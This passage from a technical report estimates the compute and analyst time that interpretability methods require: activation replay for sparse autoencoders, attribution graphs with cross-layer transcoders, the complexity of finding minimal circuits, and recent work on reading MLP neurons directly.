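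Reusing a dictionary spreads the initial compute over more models without reducing it. A developer that trains a new base model has to build a new dictionary for it. Chat models may also need latents for behavior that rarely occurs in the base model's training text, which is presumably why the Gemma team trained on conversations.

### Replaying stored activations

SAE training can reuse activations. Koriagin and colleagues tested how many different activations are needed by storing a limited set and training on it repeatedly. They kept the total number of training tokens fixed, so an SAE might train on 1.28 billion activations once each or 20 million activations 64 times each.

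Quality rose quickly as the set grew and then leveled off. The researchers looked for the smallest set that brought the explained variance to within half a percentage point of the best result. In the runs with 1.28 billion training tokens on Llama 3.1 8B, these were the results:

| Dictionary size | Different activations needed | Reduction in storage |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 64 times |
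| 32,000 | 40 million | 32 times |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 16 times |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 8 times |

Storage fell by a factor of 8 to 64 across all the budgets tested. The pattern also appeared at other layers, in three Qwen3 models and with other SAE designs. With a dictionary of 32,000 latents and half as many training tokens, the reduction was 8-fold for mathematical text and 16-fold for Python code. These reductions depend on how much loss of quality is acceptable. For the Python code, halving the acceptable loss doubled the number of activations needed.

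Larger dictionaries gain less from repetition. To describe this, Koriagin and colleagues converted repeated data into an equivalent amount of new data. If the SAE sees U different activations and repeats each of them R times after the first pass, the effective number is

U × [1 + R* × (1 − e<sup>−R/R*</sup>)].

When R is much smaller than R*, a repeated activation is nearly as good as a new one. When R is much larger, further repetition adds almost nothing, and the effective number approaches U × (1 + R*). The fitted R* was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of dictionary size, so it was about a third as large for 128,000 latents as for 16,000.

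Replay reduces the number of times the target model has to run, but each pass through the stored activations takes as much SAE training compute as before. Replay can therefore save a large share of the compute when the dictionary is small and the model is large. If the Llama results carried over to a 70-billion-parameter model, training 16,000 latents on 1.28 billion tokens would take about 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations with replay, compared with 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> without it. With 16 million latents, training the dictionary takes most of the compute, and even eliminating the compute used to generate activations would save less than a tenth of the total.

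Replay would probably help little at that size anyway. In the table, every dictionary needed about 1,250 different activations per latent. If that ratio held, 16 million latents would need about 20 billion activations, so a run of 40 billion tokens could use each of them only twice. A billion latents would need about 1.25 trillion, more than twice the 590 billion tokens the GPT-4 trend predicts for the entire run. Training on each of those activations once would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for one layer.

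This extrapolation goes almost 8,000 times beyond the largest dictionary that Koriagin and colleagues tested, so the ratio could easily change. But it could plausibly hold, because larger dictionaries are supposed to find rarer concepts, which require a larger sample. An SAE can't learn a feature that never occurs in the stored activations, however many times it trains on them. If a feature appears on a fraction p of tokens, the chance that U independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)<sup>U</sup>. For a concept that appears on one in a billion tokens, the chance that 160 million activations all miss it is about 85%.

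Under the frequency rule, 1,250 activations per latent also means that the rarest concept a dictionary can learn appears about 1,250 times in the sample, regardless of the dictionary's size. This fits the assumption that SAEs need a fixed number of examples per concept. If they do, doubling the number of latents doubles both the work per token and the number of tokens, so training compute quadruples.

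## What does it cost to trace how a model produced one answer?

Two papers that Anthropic published in March 2025 use attribution graphs to trace which latents led to a model's answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes the method and demonstrates it mostly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

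### Building a graph for one prompt

The effects of an SAE latent are hard to trace through an MLP because the latent typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explores transcoders as a way around this. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input through a wide layer of latents, only a few of which are active at a time. These latents replace the neurons, so researchers can trace influence from latent to latent.

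Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x<sub>ℓ</sub> is the stream at layer ℓ and ŷ<sub>ℓ</sub> is the predicted MLP output, then

- latents: a<sub>ℓ</sub> = JumpReLU(E<sub>ℓ</sub>x<sub>ℓ</sub>)
- prediction: ŷ<sub>ℓ</sub> = D<sub>1→ℓ</sub>a<sub>1</sub> + D<sub>2→ℓ</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + … + D<sub>ℓ→ℓ</sub>a<sub>ℓ</sub>

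E and D are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most latents inactive.

One of the paper's examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". To trace this answer, the researchers first replaced the model's MLPs with the transcoder, which produced a rough copy of the model. With the largest transcoder, the copy predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, in a test that excluded tokens the original predicted easily.

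They then correct the copy for this prompt by adding back the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one at every token and layer. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors by which the model rescales the stream. The corrections force the copy's output to match the model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

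With these parts frozen, each latent's influence on another's input is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. Suppose a latent receives 1.5 from one latent, 0.5 from another and 0.4 from an error node. Its total input is 2.4, and the first source supplies 62.5% of it. If the receiving latent supplies half of the output's input, the first source's influence along that path is 62.5% × 50%, or about 31%. A pruning program adds up these products over all paths to the output and removes the nodes and connections that contribute least.

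In the acronym graph, latents active on "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to latents that promote a D, an A and a G in the right positions. Together with a group for "say DA_", these lead to "say DAG" and the output. The researchers had to group latents by hand to see this. For example, three latents respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters here. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

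In the last step, the researchers test the graph on the original model. They reverse the sign of a group's activations and check whether the groups that depend on it weaken. Reversing "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", as expected from the graph. Reversing "say _A", a group with a single latent, barely changed the output, and an effect appeared only when the researchers set the activation to minus five times its normal value.

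### Why the transcoder is expensive

A latent needs separate decoder weights for each layer it writes to. In a model with L layers, a latent in the first layer writes to all L and a latent in the last layer writes to only one, so the average is (L + 1)/2. A 32-layer model has 32 + 31 + … + 1 = 528 pairs of layers to connect. If the residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide and each layer has 100,000 latents, each pair needs about 410 million decoder weights.

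| | One transcoder per layer | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights, 32 layers | 13 billion | 13 billion |
| Decoder weights, 32 layers | 13 billion | 216 billion |
| Decoder weights, 64 layers | 26 billion | 852 billion |

Doubling the depth nearly quadruples the cross-layer decoders if the number of latents per layer stays the same. Ameisen and colleagues estimate the training compute for two open models, with the latents counted across all layers:

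| Target model | Latents | Training tokens | Operations | Hours on one H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 3,844 |

Six operations per weight per token, the rule used earlier for SAEs, gives almost the same figure for the smaller model (4.0 × 10<sup>20</sup>).

The larger run takes 18 times as much compute for a model with about 3.5 times as many parameters. If that pattern held, compute would grow roughly as model size to the power of 2.3. But these are only two example runs, and nobody has shown that they would yield equally good graphs. More latents and more tokens account for a factor of 7.5, and greater depth and width account for the rest. Judging by the figures for Gemma Scope, the compute for the 9B model is still less than 2% of what was used to train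 the model itself.

A more capable model seems to need a larger transcoder to reach the same accuracy, as with SAEs. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents and a normalized reconstruction error of 11.5%, with 88 latents active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents and still had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active per token.

The extra weights make the graphs easier to read. On an analogy about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with single-layer ones. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen latents, and the cross-layer transcoder merged that chain into latents in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues found that, at equal training compute, cross-layer transcoders did better than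 single-layer ones on some measures and about as well on others, because they need far fewer latents in total.

Ameisen and colleagues calculated that sparse kernels, which skip inactive latents, could reduce training compute by a factor of up to half the number of layers, but they did not use them. Google DeepMind later used such kernels for Gemma Scope 2.

### What each prompt adds

Once the transcoder exists, every new prompt requires a new graph. Researchers run a backward pass through the model for each node to find what fed into it. A longer prompt has more active latents and makes each pass longer, so the compute for a full graph grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length.

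As an illustration, take a model with 70 billion parameters and 235 active latents per token, and assume that each backward pass takes two operations per parameter per token. At the chip speed assumed for the Gemma runs, a full graph would take:

| Prompt length | Backward passes | Possible connections | Time on one H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 4,700 | 11 million | about 26 seconds |
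| 2,000 tokens | 470,000 | 110 billion | about 3 days |

These times are probably too high, because the passes can skip the MLPs. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also start at the output and follow only the most influential nodes. Researchers could compute the connections once for an entire answer, since a connection between two latents doesn't depend on which output token an analyst wants to explain.

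Nobody can read millions of connections, so researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and all but about one in 500 connections, but it also removes part of the explanation. For another acronym prompt, the researchers compared four pruning thresholds. Completeness here is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that the remaining graph accounts for.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
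|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 55 nodes to 236 means more than four times as much to read for an additional 17 percentage points.

Interpreting a circuit takes longer than computing it, at least for short prompts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates a few hours of human effort per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. Most of that time presumably goes into labeling and grouping latents. Ameisen and colleagues used AI-written labels as a starting point but generally found human ones more reliable. Human labels could still be wrong. When the researchers studied how Haiku adds two-digit numbers, they checked each latent against all 10,000 problems and found that they had mislabeled many when they relied only on example passages. They expect such errors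 to be worse for concepts like refusal, which have no complete list of cases to check.

Many of these hours do not produce an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is subjective and they chose the prompts, so the rate could be quite different on a random sample of what users ask. If each attempt takes three hours, whether or not it succeeds, one satisfying account takes about 12 hours of work and explains the choice of a single token. Attempting every token of a 500-token answer would take 1,500 hours, although many tokens are routine and would not need a graph.

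A successful graph can be convincing. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph shows latents for Dallas leading to latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The model therefore uses the state as an intermediate step, but this is only part of the explanation, because the graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

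### What error nodes and frozen attention hide

An attribution graph represents the part of the activations that a dictionary misses as error nodes, and a path traced back to one of them ends there. On a prompt about patent examiners, 61% of the influence on the output ran from the prompt through latents alone when the graph used a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 37% when it used single-layer transcoders. Some graphs are much less complete. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. Scrambled text is unlike the transcoder's training data, so such failures are likely on the prompts that attackers write.

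Because attention is frozen, the graph also can't explain why the model moved information from one token to another, only what information it moved. In the acronym example, the word "National" seems to have almost no influence, possibly because it acts mainly through attention.

The researchers also asked Haiku in which year World War II ended, with three lettered options. Tracing how Chinchilla answered this kind of question had taken months of manual work. According to the graph, Haiku answered "B" because of a latent for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph leaves out the important step, which is how Haiku knew that 1945 was correct. Through further manual work, the researchers found three latents that seem to mark the correct answer, but much of the mechanism remained a guess. They write that in many cases frozen attention makes their graphs "essentially useless".

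Explaining attention would add considerably to the work of tracing an answer. How strongly one token attends to another depends on pairs of latents, one from each token. With 235 active latents per token, there are about 55,000 pairs for every two tokens, and each attention head weights them differently.

An answer can also depend on inactive latents. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are active by default, and recognizing a famous name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. A graph of the Michael Jordan prompt omits these latents because it contains only active ones. The researchers found them by comparing this prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Explaining an answer this way takes at least two graphs, and an analyst must already suspect what to compare.

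Larger transcoders reduce the error but can make the results harder to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a latent active on all of them, but found none. Latents also became more specific as the transcoder grew. With more specific latents, analysts have more to group by hand on each prompt and more trouble telling whether two prompts involve the same mechanism.

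Even a graph without errors could describe a computation that the model does not perform. On 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the real model. This is good support for individual connections. Longer chains are less certain, because after a change at one layer, the corrected copy and the real model diverged more with each later layer. This divergence was slightly worse with the largest transcoders.

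The shortcuts in cross-layer graphs may add to this problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network whose computation is known. A cross-layer transcoder can rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps, which gives the right output but doesn't show the steps the network took. The usual sparsity penalties can encourage this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes suggest very different explanations for the same behavior in real language models. Some of the reading time that a cross-layer transcoder saves may therefore come from leaving out steps the model takes.

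### Sharing the tools and speeding up the reading

Researchers outside Anthropic can now trace a model's answer without training their own transcoders. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a public library built with the research group Decode. The library uses existing transcoders to compute the graph and lets users change latents to test it. According to SourcePulse's *circuit-tracer by safety-research*, it can run on Gemma 2 2B with about 15 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single consumer card can provide. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, hosts the interface and has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

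Free tools do not reduce the hours an analyst spends reading each graph. A preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) tested whether an AI model could do one part of that work, telling apart latents that look alike. On a question about the color of grass, for example, two latents both activate on "green" and promote words for green. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect. Their connections to later latents distinguish them, since the first leads to latents for naming colors and the second to latents for the numerical color codes used in web pages.

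The researchers collected ten groups of three to five look-alike latents. In each group, only one latent affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the position of the right one from 0 (always first) to 1 (always last). Guessing would score 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Score |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Passages and the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
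| Passages and its connections to later latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than guessing when it had only the passages, which are what latents are normally labeled from. When it had all the information, the right latent in a group of four would rank 2.1 on average, compared with 2.5 for guessing. The connections help, but an analyst would still have to test the candidates one by one. The sample was also very small, at ten groups, and the researchers chose those groups because their latents were hard to tell apart.

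### How hard is it to find the right circuit?

Pruning doesn't guarantee that the remaining graph is the smallest explanation or that it holds for other prompts. Theorists have studied how much computation such guarantees would require. They treat the model as a network of components and look for a circuit that reproduces its behavior when all other components are held at fixed values.

Even checking a proposed circuit can be hard if it has to match the model on every input. A neural network can represent any logical formula with yes-or-no variables. A circuit that always outputs zero matches such a network exactly when the formula can never be true. Deciding whether a formula can ever be true is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for all formulas, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. With 100 variables, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> inputs to rule out.

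*Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) proved that a version of circuit understanding stays hard even without the usual practical obstacles, and that finding approximate solutions is infeasible too. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) used complexity theory to study circuit discovery in neural networks. The work needed depends partly on how small the circuit has to be.

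*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to distinguish four standards. The network has six parts and two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, each 0 or 1. Part 1 outputs x<sub>2</sub>, parts 2 and 3 output x<sub>1</sub>, parts 4 and 5 output 1 if the two inputs differ, and part 6 always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of parts output 1, so its output always equals x<sub>2</sub>.

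| Standard | Requirement for a matching circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks it | Parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No matching circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

Part 1 is a working circuit by itself. Someone who starts with parts 1, 2 and 3 and removes one part at a time will miss this, because parts 2 and 3 cancel each other and the circuit fails if only one of them is removed. Parts 2 and 4 also give a correct explanation, though it shares no parts with the simplest one.

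Adolfi and colleagues found a method that meets the weakest standard with a number of checks that grows only with the logarithm of the number of components. For Chinchilla's 5,200 components, that is roughly a dozen checks. Finding a locally minimal circuit can take up to about the square of the number of components, which for Chinchilla is 27 million checks, or ten months at one second each. At the same rate, a model with a million components could take about 30,000 years. Each check may also require a lot of computation. Hadad and colleagues used software that proves a circuit matches the model throughout a continuous range of inputs, and tested it on standard vision models, not language models. The proofs are useful because circuits that matched the model on sampled inputs could fail after tiny changes to those inputs.

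These results have had little effect on attribution graphs so far. The graphs cover one prompt, freeze the hardest parts of the computation and need not be minimal. A worst-case proof shows only that no fast method works for every network, and trained language models may be easier than the networks in the proofs. In Chinchilla, ranking components by their direct effect was enough to find 45 that mattered. The proofs would matter for a stronger claim, such as that no prompt can trigger a certain behavior.

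Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, address a narrower problem than searching for circuits. They calculate a guaranteed upper limit on how far an SAE or a single-layer transcoder can depart from the model when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. In GPT-2, the gap was substantial at every layer and larger in later ones. Accounting for this limit while training an SAE reduced the limit by about 90%.

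A search for paraphrases that change which latents are active found that, in the transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, a one-word synonym swap could replace roughly five or six of the 20 most active latents, averaged over the layers. A full paraphrase could replace about half. Part of this change is real, since GPT-2 predicted a different next token after 21% of the one-word swaps. Still, an analyst who has spent hours on the graph for one sentence may have to repeat some of the work for another sentence with the same meaning.

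Each of Ladner and Althoff's checks covered one layer and took a median of 1.4 minutes per sample on a laptop. They show that the computation grows with the number of latents times the square of the stream's width. Checking an SAE with 16 million latents and a stream width of 8,192 would therefore take about 74,000 times as much computation as checking the GPT-2 SAE, which has 24,576 latents and a stream width of 768. Ladner and Althoff could not yet combine the checks on separate layers into a guarantee for a whole language model, even GPT-2.

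## Can the dictionary be skipped by reading neurons directly?

Neurons come with the model, so reading them takes no extra training run. They also leave no reconstruction error, because an MLP's output is simply the sum of what its neurons contribute:

MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a<sub>m</sub>w<sub>m</sub>

Here a<sub>i</sub> is the activation of neuron i, w<sub>i</sub> is the fixed vector it writes to the residual stream, and m is the number of neurons in the layer. In most current language models an activation can be positive or negative, so a neuron can add its vector or subtract it. Researchers often study the two signs separately and call them the neuron's poles.

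Many researchers gave up on neurons because their meanings seemed too mixed to interpret. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows one neuron that responds to French text and another to six unrelated phrases. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding and trained a dictionary instead. Scores at the time were poor, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). In Anthropic's small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

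### Circuits of about 200 neurons

In November 2025, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, showed that a circuit made of neurons can be about as small as one made of SAE latents. The 2026 version, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tests this on verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". The researchers ranked neurons by their influence on that preference, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average activation. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost the whole preference. When the researchers instead set only those neurons to their average activation, the preference almost disappeared.

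Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the MLP's output, which mixes the contributions of all neurons. Circuits built from those outputs needed about 100 times as many units. The Transluce team also used a more accurate method of estimating influence, which takes one backward pass instead of the older method's ten.

The team repeated Anthropic's Dallas example on the chat version of the same model. The program found 257 influential neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the group for the general idea of a state had no effect on the top answer. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state for most of a set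 of 50 similar questions.

People still have to interpret the neurons. Someone chose those 23 neurons by hand and left 234 others out of the explanation. In the verb agreement test, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to recover 80% of the behavior. They also froze the attention patterns, which limits these circuits in the same way as attribution graphs.

### Does a typical neuron have one job?

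Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a much broader claim. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90% of neuron poles had one main function, often with small offshoots. About 7% had two related functions, and Cammarata and colleagues did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

The argument starts with InceptionV1, an image-recognition model in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both. InceptionV1's last layer had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. After making ordinary improvements to the architecture, while keeping the model size and training data the same, Cammarata found 99% to 100% of that layer's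 neurons easy to interpret.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures in language models by recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns to detect one pattern during training and then related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Whether this neuron has one function or three is partly a matter of definition, as Cammarata says. The percentage depends on how closely related two functions must be to count as one, and on how far into the weak activations an analyst looks. A Titanic neuron, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata doesn't think the exact number matters much, but it matters somewhat for estimating labor, because an analyst who read a short label such as "do it yourself" would not know to expect activations on "iy".

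Other researchers were unconvinced. According to the news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda, who had worked on the Chinchilla study, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata acknowledged that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. If they matter a lot, a model could be hard to understand even if each of its neurons were perfectly clear.

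### Switching off the weak activations

Goodfire's technical follow-up of November 10, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The model's MLPs are divided into many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In each layer, the chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons. When the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, prediction loss rose by 2.9%.

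They describe this effect as modest. On the illustrative curve used earlier for GPT-4, where each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 8%, a 2.9% rise in loss would be equivalent to losing a little more than half of the training compute. That is a real drop in ability, but much smaller than the one OpenAI reported when its dictionary of 16 million latents replaced the activations at only one layer, which was equivalent to losing nine-tenths of the compute. The two models differ too much for an exact comparison.

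The model was also using more than the 320 neurons, because each layer has a shared expert that processes every token, and the test left it untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under this rule when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

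Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for the great majority of their effect. The researchers had AI agents write descriptions of the neurons and checked them in several ways:

- A judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
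- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron, measured against the most that could be repaired. This applies to strong activations.
- Text written from the description could activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds because random text is an easy comparison. The description "ships" would score well for a neuron that responds to the Titanic, since few random passages mention ships, even though it doesn't distinguish the Titanic from other ships. A vague description is less likely to pass the simulation test. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated meanings. Their claim is mainly about the strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, which have most of the effect on later layers.

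### What a neuron adds to the stream

A neuron that activates in unrelated situations may still do the same thing in all of them. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give an example from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's Fellows Program. One neuron activates on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a question about the fourth Gospel, whose author is John. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

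Shone and Dunlap therefore looked at what neurons write to the residual stream, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This doesn't rule out neurons that contribute different concepts in different contexts. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so analysts would not have to learn a new vocabulary for each layer. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

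Even if MLP neurons are free of superposition, the residual stream may not be. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition in both places would create too much interference. If so, reading neurons would be a good way to learn what an MLP does, but researchers who want to read the residual stream would still need something like a dictionary.

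Neurons have had mixed results in practical uses. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons chosen by their descriptions, top passages and outputs, without labeled examples. These neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than keyword and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Using them to change a model's behavior worked about as well as using trained methods. Comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning also helped an auditor find behaviors that the fine-tuning had hidden in a model.

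### Neurons and transcoders on the same models

The most direct comparison is Shabalin and Piotrowski's *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). They kept only the strongest neurons on each token, so that an MLP works like a small transcoder already built into the model. In Gemma 3 4B, this initially reconstructed the MLP's output worse than always guessing the average (an unexplained variance above 1). They then trained a linear correction, a single square matrix applied to the result. With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders, even though the neurons still reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Part of what transcoders learn therefore seems to improve reconstruction without helping the model predict text.

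The correction takes little compute to train compared with a dictionary. If the stream is d numbers wide, the correction matrix has d² weights, while a transcoder with n latents has about 2dn. With 262,000 latents and Gemma 3 4B's width of 2,560, the transcoder has about 200 times as many weights as the matrix.

Neurons did poorly on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for a unit that detects each one. The best transcoder latent had its strongest activation on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while neurons almost never did. Neurons in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, reached 20.1%, presumably because that model has many more of them. Neurons were also harder to interpret at weaker activations. They scored about as well as transcoder latents at the top of their activation range, but noticeably worse on a sample from the whole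 range.

Many latents closely match a single neuron in both what they detect and what they write. In the later layers of the models tested, these latents typically accounted for more than half of all latent activations. The share grew with model size. Between the 1-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models, the proportion of late-layer latents that match a neuron rose from 5.9% to 37.1%, and their share of activations rose from 57.9% to 82.8%. Shabalin and Piotrowski link the growing number of matches to dictionary size, which stayed the same while the larger models had more neurons. A developer who trains such a dictionary is therefore paying largely to recover neurons that are already in the model.

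These copies are also the most reproducible part of a dictionary. The researchers trained transcoders of several sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and looked for latents that recurred when they repeated the training with a different random seed.

| Dictionary size | Latents that recur | Recurring latents that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

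A dictionary about 30 times larger had only a little over twice as many recurring latents. About half of the recurring latents in the largest dictionary match no single neuron (last row), which casts doubt on Shabalin and Piotrowski's conclusion that latents resembling neurons may be the only consistent structure that transcoders learn from the MLP. A dictionary may also still be worth training in early layers, where few latents resemble neurons.

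### How many neurons does a larger model need?

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model, so their result can't show how sparsity changes with model size. On November 28, inneratom-ai published a test of 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token, across all layers.

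Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The same happened in all four families of dense models, meaning those without experts.

| Family | Sizes | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed | Implied exponent |
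|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100 times | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23 times | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times | 0.57 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7 times | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times | 0.43 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4 times | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times | 0.24 |

The exponent in the last column is the logarithm of the growth in neurons divided by the logarithm of the growth in parameters. An exponent of 1 would mean that the two grow in proportion, but all four are below 1, so the number of neurons grows more slowly. At the Gemma rate, a model ten times larger needs about 4.5 times as many neurons per token, and at the Granite rate about 1.8 times. Each exponent rests on only the smallest and largest models of a family. In OLMo and Granite these two are close in size, so the lower exponents are especially uncertain.

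The total number of neurons, and so the number of descriptions to write, is also finite and known. The figures for the largest Gemma imply about 1.3 million neurons across all layers, or 2.7 million poles. At one minute each, one person would need about 22 working years to label every pole. At the same hasty rate, labeling the live latents in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take a hundred years.

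An analyst can't read 286,000 neuron descriptions to understand everything the model needs on one token. Anthropic's transcoder for Haiku had only 235 active latents per token, but it left more than a fifth of the MLP outputs unexplained. Analysts who study one narrow behavior need far fewer neurons, as the verb agreement circuit shows, because most active neurons have little to do with that behavior. No one has measured how the size of such circuits changes with model size, and that growth rate would be a better guide to the labor involved.

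### Which text was the neuron tested on?

The scale test also raised a problem with neurons in mixture-of-experts models. These neurons look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sends them. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting.

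This doesn't make the neurons any less readable in use, since the model never runs them on the other tokens. But it means that part of the explanation lies in the router, which analysts would also have to interpret, and that results from experts may not carry over to dense models. The effect may also be weaker in Goodfire's own test model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. inneratom-ai had not yet checked that model. The post invited Goodfire to respond, but it had no comments by the next day.

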